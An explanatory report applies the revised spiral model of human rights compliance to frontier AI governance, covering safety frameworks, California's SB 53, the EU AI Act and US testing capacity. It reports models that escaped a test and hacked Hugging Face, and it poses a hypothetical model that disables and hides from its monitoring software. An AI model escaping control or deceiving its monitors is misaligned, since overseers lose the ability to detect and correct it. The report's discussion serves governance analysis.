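# Scope conditions of the revised spiral model applied to frontier AI governance

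## What does the revised spiral model say?

The spiral model is a political science theory of how governments that abuse human rights come to respect them. *The Power of Human Rights* (Risse, Ropp and Sikkink 1999), a volume of country studies, describes five phases that start with repression and end with lasting good conduct. *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (Risse, Ropp and Sikkink 2013) revises the model. It concentrates on the last part of the process, where an actor has already accepted a norm (a shared standard of how a certain kind of actor ought to behave) and may or may not keep to it. It also covers great powers, companies and guerrilla groups, as well as repressive governments. Its main addition is a set of scope conditions, which are circumstances that make a causal process more or less likely to work.

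Several frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, have published safety frameworks. These policies set out which risks the companies test for and what they will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Governments have also signed declarations and passed some laws. Whether such promises change what developers do is close to the question Risse and colleagues asked about torture and labour rights. They were not writing about AI, so anything their conditions imply for it is an inference from a theory based on other cases.

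### The boomerang and the five phases

The model grew out of the "boomerang", an idea that Margaret Keck and Sikkink published in 1998. When a government ignores or jails a group of citizens who have a complaint against it, they send their evidence abroad to human rights organisations, churches, exiles and sympathetic officials. This transnational network publicly accuses the government and lobbies international organisations and liberal states, which then put pressure on it too. The idea is called a boomerang because the complaint returns to the country where it began, now with foreign support.

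A spiral is a series of these boomerang throws. Each one gives domestic groups a little more room to organise and gather evidence for the next. The government therefore faces pressure "from above" and "from below", as the political scientist Alison Brysk put it, and *The Power of Human Rights* (1999) argues that change requires both.

The path begins with repression, which can last for many years. The government silences its opponents, so too little information gets out for anyone abroad to make a case against it. *Introduction and overview*, Risse and Ropp's opening chapter of the 2013 book, describes the next phase, denial, as one of outrage. The network now has enough evidence to accuse the government, and officials reject both the charge and the norm behind it, typically on the ground that foreigners have no business interfering. Denial still counts as progress, because a government that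 argues about a norm has begun to discuss it with people who hold it. Risse and Ropp see that discussion as the way into socialization, the process by which an actor comes to follow a group's norms, whether from conviction or because it knows what the group expects.

If the pressure continues, the government tries to relieve it with tactical concessions, which are promises or gestures that are easy to make but that critics can later hold the government to. It frees a few prisoners, tolerates a demonstration, and perhaps signs a treaty. Rulers tend to underestimate the effect of these concessions, which domestic groups use to mobilise. This phase is also dangerous, because a government that sees the opposition growing may return to unrestrained repression instead of conceding more.

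In the fourth phase, the norm gains prescriptive status, meaning the government stops disputing it. The government ratifies the relevant treaties, changes domestic law and sets up institutions such as a human rights commission or a complaints procedure, and its officials routinely refer to the norm. Its conduct changes, and stays changed, only in the fifth phase, rule-consistent behaviour. The 1999 version of the model explained this final step as a domestic contest in which local supporters of the norm used foreign backing to defeat its local opponents.

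Chile, which Ropp and Sikkink studied for the 1999 volume, went through the whole sequence. After the coup of September 1973, General Augusto Pinochet's forces killed or tortured thousands of people. The first phase was short, because churches, exiles and foreign organisations got word out within weeks. In the denial phase that followed, the government agreed in 1975 to admit a United Nations working group and then cancelled the visit. By that time lawyers protected by the churches were documenting arrests, and the United States Congress had begun to restrict military aid. The concessions came in the second half of the decade. The government released several hundred prisoners, dissolved its most feared secret police force in 1977, though it created another to replace it, and admitted the UN group in 1978. Abuses went on, but the opposition had gained enough room to hold mass street protests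 in 1983. In 1988 Chile ratified the UN convention against torture, days before Pinochet lost a plebiscite on staying in power. An elected government took office in March 1990 and appointed a truth commission, but an amnesty that the military had decreed in 1978 still kept many officers out of court.

Human rights improvements in Chile and nearly every other case in the 1999 volume came with a change of regime. *Human Rights* (Risse and Börzel 2012), a working paper that condenses chapters 1 and 4 of the later book, names Morocco as the one exception. This overlap makes it hard to separate the effect of outside pressure from that of democratization, particularly as the pressure may have helped bring democratization about.

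The editors had paired successes (Chile, South Africa, the Philippines, Poland and Czechoslovakia) with harder cases (Guatemala, Kenya, Uganda, Morocco, Tunisia and Indonesia). They saw three processes in these countries: instrumental adaptation (conceding because it is advantageous), argumentation, and habitualization, in which following the norm becomes routine. They thought the pattern held across regions and types of regime, though countries moved unevenly and at different times. They also observed that the phases grew shorter between the 1960s and the 1990s. Eleven countries, most of them influenced by the same late Cold War decade, are a narrow base for a general theory, and Risse and Ropp themselves trace several of the model's gaps to the period in which they developed it.

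### Why the authors revised it

The weak point of the 1999 model was its last step, from committing to human rights to complying with them. After 1999, several statistical studies, including work by Linda Keith, Oona Hathaway, and Emilie Hafner-Burton with Kiyoteru Tsutsui, found that ratifying a human rights treaty does not by itself lead a state to respect it. Some scholars even suggested that violations got worse after ratification. Risse and Ropp reply that a signature was never sufficient in the 1999 model, because continuous pressure had to follow it. They also believe that the statistical and case-study research agree more than people think, once the statistical studies account for factors such as regime type. But they accept the larger criticism that they had said too little about how, and under what conditions, an actor moves from commitment to compliance.

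By the time of the revision, every state had ratified at least one human rights treaty, so observers could no longer learn much about a government from whether it had made such a commitment.

Another problem was that the 1999 volume relied on four unstated assumptions, which Risse and Börzel list. The first two were that states that violate rights are consolidated, with a monopoly on the means of violence and the power to carry out their decisions, and that they violate rights on purpose. The other two were that the perpetrators are mostly agents of the state, and that non-state actors promote the norms through campaigns and lobbying. Together, these assumptions describe a government in full control of its country that chooses to abuse people until others make it stop.

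The original spiral model fits Pinochet's Chile well enough, but it does not fit a government that has signed every treaty and cannot control its own police, or a country where militias, criminal organisations or multinational companies commit the worst abuses. In such places, a campaign that gives the government stronger reasons to stop abuses may achieve nothing, because the government is not committing them or could not stop them if it tried.

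*The Power of Human Rights* (1999) also assumed a core of liberal democracies that kept the rules and could teach them to others, and it did not examine how powerful states comply. The conduct of the United States after the attacks of September 2001, and China's long resistance to human rights pressure, made that omission awkward. Chapters 8 and 9 of *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013) cover these two countries. Chapters 11 and 12 cover companies, which the 1999 book had barely considered as violators.

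Critics also objected that the model contained a hidden ideological agenda, assumed that history moves in one direction, relied on loosely measured variables and neglected situations where one norm competes with another. Risse and Ropp report these charges but call them "alleged". They do concede the omissions, and the revision mostly repairs those.

### Commitment and compliance

The 2013 book relies on definitions of commitment and compliance. For Risse and Ropp, an actor commits when it accepts a norm as valid and binding on itself. A state normally does this by signing or ratifying a treaty. The requirement is lower for a company, non-governmental organisation or rebel group, which must at least state that it intends to treat a code of conduct as obligatory, even if the code is voluntary. Compliance is sustained behaviour and domestic practice that conform to the norm, so a government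 that stops beating prisoners only while inspectors are visiting does not comply.

In the revised model, commitment and compliance are the two ends of a continuum, and the later phases of the old model fall along it. Tactical concessions are near the commitment end because governments usually sign their first treaties in that phase. Prescriptive status is in the middle, and rule-consistent behaviour is at the compliance end. Prescriptive status corresponds to the *output* of compliance and rule-consistent behaviour to its *outcome*, a distinction borrowed from research on how states obey international law. For example, a statute against torture and an office that hears complaints are outputs, while the outcome is how detainees are treated.

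The distinction guards against the common mistake of treating an impressive set of laws and institutions as evidence that conduct has changed. The fifth phase is also harder to study than the fourth. Anyone can look up whether a state has ratified a convention, but establishing what happens in its police stations takes witnesses, access and time.

### Four mechanisms

How does an actor move along the continuum? Risse and Börzel identify four social mechanisms, each with its own logic.

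Coercion takes away the choice of whether to comply. It comes either from outside the state, through force, or from inside it, through courts and police who enforce the law. Both work through hierarchical authority, with someone using their power to command. Coercion ranges from everyday cases, such as a court ordering a ministry to stop a practice, to the extreme case of military intervention under the "responsibility to protect", the idea that other states may step in when rulers will not or cannot protect their people from mass atrocities.

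With incentives, the actor still decides, but others change what it gains or loses from its choice. They can punish violations with sanctions or reward good conduct with, for example, foreign aid. Political scientists call this the logic of consequences because the actor weighs the consequences of each option. Risse and Börzel think that incentives do more than coercion to turn commitments into behaviour, but they grant that a sanction heavy enough to leave no real alternative amounts to coercion.

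Persuasion works on what an actor believes or considers appropriate. The actor may be argued into changing its mind for good reasons. It may also follow what the literature calls the logic of appropriateness, asking what a government or company of its kind is supposed to do and then doing it. Persuasion lasts longer than incentives, because sanctions and rewards leave the actor's interests unchanged, so its reason to comply ends when they do. Risse and Börzel describe success through the better argument alone as extremely rare in international affairs, and say that campaigners and governments mostly combine arguing with incentives.

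Naming and shaming also belongs under persuasion, and it works only if the accused, or some audience that matters to the accused, believes in the norm. A government that does not accept the ban on torture can still be embarrassed before voters or allies who do. If neither the government nor anyone it cares about accepts the ban, the accusation informs people but does not shame the government.

Capacity-building, the creation of the institutions, skills and resources that compliance requires, was missing from the 1999 model. It came from the "management" school of Abram and Antonia Chayes, who argued in the 1990s that states often break international rules without wanting to, because they lack money, staff or control. Capacity-building helps states act on a motive to comply but does not supply one, and sanctions and shaming cannot make up for missing capacity. A study of compliance with European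 Union law by Tanja Börzel and colleagues, which Risse and Börzel cite, offers some statistical support from outside human rights. It found that differences in state capacity explained much of the variation in compliance, alongside factors such as power.

Anyone applying pressure therefore has to work out whether a government is unwilling to comply, which calls for sanctions, courts or shame, or unable to comply, which calls for training and institutions. This is hard because an unwilling government has good reason to claim that it is unable.

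### Five scope conditions

The mechanisms work better in some settings than in others, and the scope conditions are meant to identify where they work well. Risse and Börzel say there are four conditions but describe five, perhaps because they count material and social vulnerability as a pair. Two of the five, regime type and statehood, apply only to states. The other three, centralization of implementation, material vulnerability and social vulnerability, apply to any actor whose behaviour has to change, including companies.

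*Regime type* is whether a government is democratic or authoritarian. Beth Simmons found in her statistical work that democracies are much more likely to comply with human rights norms. Risse and Börzel expect courts and shaming to work best on stable democracies, whose institutions already embody the norm, and autocracies to respond more to sanctions and rewards.

*Statehood* is the capacity of central authorities to implement and enforce their decisions and to control the means of violence. It is limited where they lack either capacity and consolidated where they have both. An area of limited statehood can be a territory, a policy field or a part of the population, and it can lie inside a state that otherwise functions. Risse and Börzel point to southern Italy, where the state has been unable to enforce the law on people tied to the mafia, and to the drug trade in New York, London, Paris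 and Berlin. Statehood does not depend on whether a government is good. A dictatorship whose orders everyone obeys has consolidated statehood, which a well-meaning democracy may lack.

*Centralization of implementation* concerns how many separate actors must act before the rule takes effect. Simmons explains the relatively good record of the norm against the death penalty by noting that public authorities carry out executions centrally, so outsiders can easily see whether they have stopped. Torture is harder to stop because a government has much less control over local police in most countries than over its army, which it commands through a clear chain and can forbid to torture with some hope of success. Among non-state actors, rebel groups with a clear hierarchy respect humanitarian rules more often than loosely organized ones, according to Hyeran Jo and Katherine Bryant in chapter 13, and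 a company finds labour standards harder to honour the longer its supply chain is.

*Material vulnerability* is exposure to economic, legal or military pressure from others. Great powers can withstand a campaign that would hurt a small state, and a consumer boycott costs a small firm proportionally more than an oil major. Risse and Börzel consider this too obvious to need much explanation, and at one point say that powerful actors are less vulnerable "by definition". This is a weakness, because if "powerful" partly means able to resist pressure, the condition explains nothing until someone measures exposure separately, for instance by how much of a firm's revenue depends on the people who are angry with it.

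*Social vulnerability* is an actor's exposure to losing standing in a group it wants to belong to. It depends on how much the actor cares about membership and how much the group cares about the norm. States that are insecure about their identity or trying to improve their international standing are more exposed. Rebels who expect to win also seem more exposed, since Jo and Bryant found that groups likely to take over the government begin to observe humanitarian law because they want recognition.

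On this point, *The Persistent Power of Human Rights* (2013) corrects *The Power of Human Rights* (1999), which described social pressure as running one way, from those who upheld human rights to those who violated them. The 2013 book argues that some of the accused can respond with a counter-discourse, a rival justification that lets an actor reject criticism without losing standing. An actor's reputation can therefore protect it from a norm as well as tie it to one. Several Asian governments used a counter-discourse in the 1990s when they set "Asian values" against what they described as a Western idea of rights. Enough people found the argument respectable for it to help those governments deflect criticism.

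Each of the five conditions makes compliance more or less likely, but none determines it. Risse and Börzel found that some states with weak control over their territory, including Mali, Niger and Papua New Guinea, did not systematically violate civil rights. They concluded that consolidated statehood is not necessary for compliance. They work out the combined effect of opposing conditions only for regime type and statehood.

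### Who promises and who must change

To define centralization, the revised spiral model distinguishes the rule addressee, the actor that makes the commitment, from the rule target, the actor whose behaviour must change for the commitment to be kept. Implementation is decentralized when the two are different actors, or when the addressee is only one of several targets. This distinction is especially important when the model is applied to companies.

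When a state commits to banning torture by its soldiers, the addressee and the target are nearly the same, since the government that signs also gives the orders. They differ when a state promises to protect women or children from violence in the home. International law holds the state responsible, but private people have to change what they do, sometimes against long-standing custom, and the state can influence them only through laws, police, schools and persuasion. Risse and Börzel expect compliance to be hardest in such cases, especially under limited statehood. A company that adopts a code of conduct for its own factories is both addressee and target, at least until its suppliers become involved.

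Both arrangements exist in frontier AI. When governments sign a declaration on AI safety, they are the addressees, and the targets are largely the companies that train the models. When a developer publishes a safety framework, it binds itself. By the logic of the 2013 book, the second kind of promise should be easier to carry out because no one has to pass it down. This logic does not address how demanding the promise is or who would notice if the company broke it.

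The split also affects whom campaigners should pressure. The boomerang was designed for governments, and it puts pressure on the addressee. Where companies or rebel groups are the main violators, Risse and Börzel argue, campaigners can use the same mechanisms on them directly. A company has neither a regime type nor statehood, so only three of the five conditions apply to it, and the other two matter through the government that is supposed to regulate it. This leaves out the possibility that a company, too, may be unable rather than unwilling to do what it has promised. Capacity-building is among the four mechanisms, but the only scope condition that deals with capacity is about states.

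## Which norms apply to frontier AI, and what counts as complying?

Judging whether an actor has complied requires a norm to compare its behaviour with. Governments agreed on the wording of the norm against torture in a 1984 UN convention, but frontier AI has no equivalent text. It has company pledges, three American state laws, a European regulation with a voluntary code attached, Chinese rules written mainly for another purpose, and non-binding UN resolutions. The candidate norms are that developers should publish a safety framework and follow it, test models for dangerous capabilities before release, and report serious incidents. Two further candidates are that humans should keep control of certain decisions, and that some uses or capabilities should be prohibited altogether (campaigners call these "red lines").

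### Safety frameworks

The norm on safety frameworks has the widest support. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025, and to define the level at which a risk becomes intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. The number of signatories later reached 20. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS of nine laws, bills and voluntary texts up to June 2026, places these commitments among the two lightest. No authority can punish a breach, and outside graders have given most signatories poor marks.

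The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, turned a similar promise into a legal duty. Since January 2026, a large frontier developer has had to write, publish and comply with a framework. The duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. A company that breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

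New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act reached its final form in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to write rules under the act. Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law that copies much of the other two. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Illinois law's first duties start in January 2027 and its framework duty in January 2028.

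The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, since August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Californian threshold, and to smaller ones that the EU's AI Office designates. Their providers must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report incidents and protect it against theft and attack. A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet these duties and includes a safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could start fining providers in August 2026.

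In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed a separate pledge drawn up by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models and be more open about them, but did not promise to hold back a model that crossed a danger threshold.

### Testing and incident reporting

Almost everyone accepts that developers should test for dangerous capabilities, but there is disagreement over who should do the testing. The EU Act lets developers evaluate their own models. Its code calls for outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer cannot find suitable experts. Under SB 53, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk no later than the model's release and state how far outsiders took part, but it can lawfully state that none did. As CSIS recounts, California's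 legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 and then removed it, and New York's dropped a similar requirement after fierce opposition.

Illinois is the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. According to Latham & Watkins, the auditor assesses whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. Neither of these tasks requires the auditor to test a model. In September 2026 California added another law, SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent safety assessments, according to the Manteca Bulletin's *Newsom signs McNerney's bill to assess potential AI safety risks*.

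The federal government relies on developers' voluntary cooperation. A June 2026 executive order created a scheme through which they can show the government their models before release. Five developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI) have agreements with the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models. China's rules are formally stricter. Since August 2023, its interim measures on generative AI have required a security assessment before the public launch of any service that could sway public opinion. But the assessment mostly covers illegal and politically forbidden content, so passing it gives little indication of whether a model could help someone build a weapon.

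The EU Act and all three state laws require incident reports, but the Seoul commitments do not. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York and Illinois have the same 24-hour rule but otherwise allow only 72 hours. The EU code allows 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The EU also counts more events as incidents than the states do, including violations of fundamental rights and serious damage to the environment.

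### Human control, red lines and the United Nations

The other two norms have much less support. SB 53 lists a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" as a source of catastrophic risk and requires large developers' frameworks to address models that get around oversight inside the company. Neither provision reserves any decision for a human. The EU Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those employers use to select staff, but that duty does not apply yet and concerns particular uses more than frontier models. The presidents of the United States and China have endorsed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, in a statement without treaty force.

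The clearest legal prohibitions are also European. Since February 2025 the EU has banned certain uses of AI, including social scoring and some forms of manipulation. No binding international text bans building a model with a given capability. The closest is the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model above an intolerable level of risk, which each company defines for itself. In September 2025 a group of scientists, former officials and Nobel laureates called on governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026. Legislators in the United States have meanwhile moved away from one of the strongest restraints proposed, a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. California's SB 1047 included it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and CSIS finds no such provision in any of the newer state bills.

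The UN texts cover many states but give developers no specific duties, so a company could hardly break them. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI without a vote, and in 2025 it created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue between governments.

| Text | Who has accepted it | Status in December 2026 | Nearest phase of the spiral |
|---|---|---|---|
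| Seoul commitments | 20 companies | Voluntary | Tactical concession |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU | In force since August 2025 | Prescriptive status |
| EU code of practice | Most large Western developers, not Meta | Voluntary way to show compliance with the Act | Between the two |
| California SB 53 | California | In force since January 2026 | Prescriptive status |
| New York RAISE Act | New York | Starts January 2027 | Prescriptive status |
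| Illinois AI Safety Measures Act | Illinois | Starts January 2027, audits from 2028 | Prescriptive status |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Federal government, participating companies | Voluntary | Tactical concession |
| Chinese generative AI measures | China | In force since August 2023 | Prescriptive status, mainly for control of content |
| Chinese industry commitments | 17 companies | Voluntary | Tactical concession |
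| UN resolutions | UN member states | Not binding | Tactical concession |

### Why the texts belong where they do

The phases of the spiral describe actors, so each entry in the last column is a judgment about whoever accepted the text. The Seoul signatories committed themselves in Risse and Ropp's sense, since they said they would treat a code as obligatory. But the promise was easy to make and gave critics something to hold them to later, as tactical concessions do. The fit is imperfect, because actors normally make tactical concessions after first denying the charge, whereas several developers had voluntarily published frameworks before Seoul.

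California is an easier case, because its government no longer disputes the norm and is building laws and offices around it. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed the milder SB 53 a year later. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules and revived parts of the bill he had rejected, as LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports. In November his office announced next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Sacramento is now debating how much to require, while Washington is still debating whether to require anything, and a presidential order of December 2025 set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It would therefore be wrong to credit the United States as a whole with prescriptive status.

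OpenAI is harder to classify. It opposed SB 53 in 2025. In August 2026, after its own models had escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation (Syzov, 2026, *OpenAI Calls on California to Strengthen AI Safety Bill*, title translated from Ukrainian). It also hoped that compatible state laws would become the basis of a national standard. OpenAI may have accepted a norm, or it may have made a concession at a bad moment that requires nothing of it until the legislature acts. How it lobbies on an actual amendment that threatens to slow a release would be better evidence than its statement.

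Frontier AI laws often require companies to do what the larger ones already did, whereas human rights treaties usually asked governments to do something new. SB 53's findings describe published frameworks as an established but uneven industry practice, and CSIS observes that the modest bills, which mirror that practice, became law while the more demanding ones failed. CSIS attributes the similarity of the texts to "coevolution", in which the same companies, academics and campaign groups helped draft laws in several places at once. A norm can become law quickly when the companies it targets helped write it. For the same reason, good compliance in the first year may be weak evidence that the law changed anything.

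### What makes compliance hard to measure

A developer that skips a test for biological weapons risk may harm nobody, whereas torture always has a victim, who may survive to testify. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Such incidents are so rare that even a careless developer could go years without one. A clean record is therefore weak evidence of compliance, and an observer has to check what precautions the developer took.

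Developers largely choose their own precautions. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to describe how it defines and assesses danger thresholds, but does not say where those thresholds should lie. A vague framework is much harder to violate than a strict, detailed one, so the law gives companies some reason to write vaguely. A developer can also change its thresholds, provided that it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. A model that was too dangerous under the old framework might then be acceptable under the new one, and the developer would have complied throughout.

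*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, defends letting companies design their own practices, because they hold much of the expertise and the state does not yet know enough to set good rules. The state can then use the companies' disclosures as evidence for later policy. This is a reasonable case for the law as a first step, but it means that complying with SB 53 is partly a matter of meeting a duty to inform, which is easier to check than a duty to be safe. In September 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to, including on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). Outsiders can notice a missing document much more easily than they can show that a published one rested on poor tests.

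Sometimes outsiders cannot tell whether a law covers a model. Using estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counted only three models above California's computing threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more above the EU's. Developers seldom publish how much computing they used, so the true number may well be higher. California's SB 53 gives the state's Department of Technology until January 2027 to recommend whether to change the law's definitions, and directs it to prefer definitions that people outside the company can verify.

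The standard also keeps changing. A developer that published a framework and hired no outside auditor met the strictest American state law of January 2026, but the same conduct will violate Illinois law in 2028. Most, but not all, of the changes have made the law stricter. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York cut its maximum penalties by 90%, so a first violation can now cost a developer $1 million and each later one $3 million.

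### Dai and the compliance gap

The studies of treaty ratification that prompted the revised spiral model also led many people to doubt that human rights treaties work at all. In *The compliance gap and the efficacy of international human rights*, chapter 5 of the 2013 book, political scientist Xinyuan Dai responds that an institution's influence is the difference between what a state does and what it would have done without the institution. The gap between commitment and compliance does not measure this. Even a weak treaty can have influence, because groups inside the country can use its text against their government.

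The two measures can diverge widely. Suppose a developer tests its models for two kinds of danger and has promised nothing. Its compliance gap is zero. Under pressure, it promises to test for six and tests for four. The gap is now two, and a critic can truthfully say that the company breaks its word, even though it tests for twice as many dangers as before. A second developer already tests for four dangers, promises to test for those four and continues as before. Its gap is zero, but the promise hasn't changed what it does.

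Dai's argument implies that neither broken nor kept pledges prove whether pledging worked for frontier AI. But the argument can also excuse too much, since any failure looks better when compared with an imagined worse outcome. Anyone who claims that a norm had an effect needs evidence of what would have happened without it, such as a developer's practice before it signed, or the practice of a similar developer that never signed. That comparison is difficult for safety frameworks because the large developers adopted them at around the same time and watched one another while they did so. A gap also matters in itself when the question is whether people are safe. If safety requires tests for six dangers, a company that tests for only four does too little, even if it has improved.

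### An example: reporting an incident in California

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. Three involve actual harm: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the trained numbers that determine its outputs) and death or injury results, a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm, or a developer loses control of a model and death or injury results. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

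Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the Hugging Face hack. The wording suggests this is because breaking into another company's systems is on the list only if it causes injury or catastrophic loss, or involves the kind of deception just described. On that reading, OpenAI could have told the state nothing and still complied. In the revised spiral model's terms, the output (a statute and a reporting office) was in place, but it did not determine whether the authorities learned of serious incidents, which is the outcome the public presumably wanted.

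Suppose instead that a model in daily use inside a company switches off the software that monitors it and hides having done so, and that this plainly meets the fourth definition. If the company complies, the Office will have a report dated within 15 days of the company's first record that staff had discovered the incident. The report will match the company's logs, and the company will correct it if more facts emerge.

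Evasion would show up in the same logs. Staff might have described the event as deception in their messages while managers filed it as a software fault, or an employee might have warned the state's Attorney General before the company told anyone. A developer could also evade the rule more subtly by cutting back its monitoring, since the 15 days run from discovery and it would then discover less to report. A drop in monitoring with no technical reason would be a sign of this, particularly after an embarrassing incident.

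A developer that is unable to comply would have had monitoring running and staff assigned to it, but would have missed the incident because the model was good at concealment. It would report late, after an outsider or a newer tool exposed the problem, and would then spend money on fixing the gap in its monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model may be permanently unable to comply, because anyone can download and run the model's trained parameters, and the company cannot see what happens on other people's computers.

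To outsiders, all three cases can look the same as one in which the developer had no incident to report. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the Office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027, so outsiders will be unable to match a report to a company. Members of the public can also report incidents, so the Office can check whether the developer concerned reported them too. A low total would be reassuring only if the public also reported few incidents and an inspection had found that the developers' monitoring worked.

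## Can the states that host frontier developers enforce rules on them?

Laws such as California's SB 53 depend on a government that can notice when a company breaks them and respond. In the revised spiral model, this capacity is part of statehood. Most frontier developers have their headquarters in the United States or China, and few people would call either state weak. But even a strong state can have limited statehood in a single policy field, and frontier AI may be one.

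### Areas of limited statehood

Risse and Börzel distinguish limited statehood from state failure, which they consider rare. An area of limited statehood can be territorial (as in Pakistan's tribal areas), social or sectoral. Frontier AI would be a sectoral one. In *Human rights in areas of limited statehood* (2013), chapter 4 of the later book, they argue that fully consolidated statehood is the exception today.

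To separate unwilling governments from unable ones, Risse and Börzel combine statehood with regime type in a table of four cells:

| | Consolidated statehood | Limited statehood |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian regime | Violates rights because it is unwilling to respect them | Violates rights because it is both unwilling and unable |
| Democratic regime | Mostly complies | Violates rights because it is unable to protect them |

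They then placed 129 developing and transition countries on these two dimensions, using the Bertelsmann Transformation Index, a German rating. Most of the countries with poor civil rights records were authoritarian or semi-authoritarian states with limited statehood. China and Russia were both among the countries with incomplete statehood. The index does not rate long-established democracies such as the United States.

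The table uses democracy as a sign of willingness. Democracies condemn torture in principle, so the assumption is fair there, but it is a poor one about AI because an elected government can decide not to regulate an industry. If the United States failed to enforce rules on developers, a reader of the table would conclude that it was unable to, when it might have chosen not to, so willingness needs separate evidence.

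### What officials would have to know

The US and Chinese governments have ample power over companies, which they can tax, sue and close down. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the AI agencies in both countries, reports that the Commerce Department recently used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model, out of concern that adversaries could get round its safeguards. In China, companies need clearance from the internet regulator before offering generative AI services to the public. If statehood means only that a government can make companies obey, frontier AI is not an area of limited statehood in either country.

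Some rules, however, require specialised knowledge to enforce. Officials can easily check whether a company has stopped serving foreigners. A rule against releasing any model that could help someone build a biological weapon is much harder to enforce. Before each release, officials would have to find out what the model can do and judge the company's evidence that it is safe.

Evaluators can't simply read a model's abilities off the billions of numbers it consists of, so they mostly learn what it can do by giving it tasks. According to IFP, a Washington think tank, this takes a lot of skilled labour because a model's results depend heavily on the software around it, and testers must try many set-ups to find the best it can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to check whether it failed because a question was flawed or succeeded by brute force. Developers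 also keep much of what they know about their models secret from competitors.

### The American testing centre

Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. The bodies that know most about testing models cannot give companies orders, and the agencies that can give orders lack specialists who can evaluate models.

The main American body with expertise is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is part of NIST, the federal standards institute. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its duties include making voluntary agreements with developers, leading unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and guarding American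 technology against burdensome foreign regulation. NIST lists no power to inspect a company, fine it or delay a release.

The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP puts its funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million because it also counts part of a loan from a government technology fund. IFP estimates that the centre needs $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI plan requires of it. IFP campaigns for a larger centre, so that estimate may be too high. But even IFP's minimal version of the centre, with basic tests and little contact with industry, would cost $26 million a year. The administration has requested $27 million for 2027.

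The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the White House pushed out Collin Burns four days after he started, a decision Asia Society links to his earlier work as a researcher at Anthropic. His successor resigned within months, and ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent director. Two former officials said the White House had asked staff to report to it informally, and critics fear this could lead to altered or muted findings.

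In June, officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations while agencies implemented a new executive order. Senator Ted Budd raised those reports with two White House officials in his *CAISI Letter* (2026). The centre kept working, since its website lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released on 16 June, but ABC News described the publication of research as still halted in November. The halt makes the centre less useful to anyone outside the federal government, such as a state regulator in Sacramento, who cannot use unpublished results.

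The US government's access to models has improved. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called it a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first. But access is uneven across agencies. According to IFP, the agency that defends the country's critical infrastructure still could not use Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, weeks after its release.

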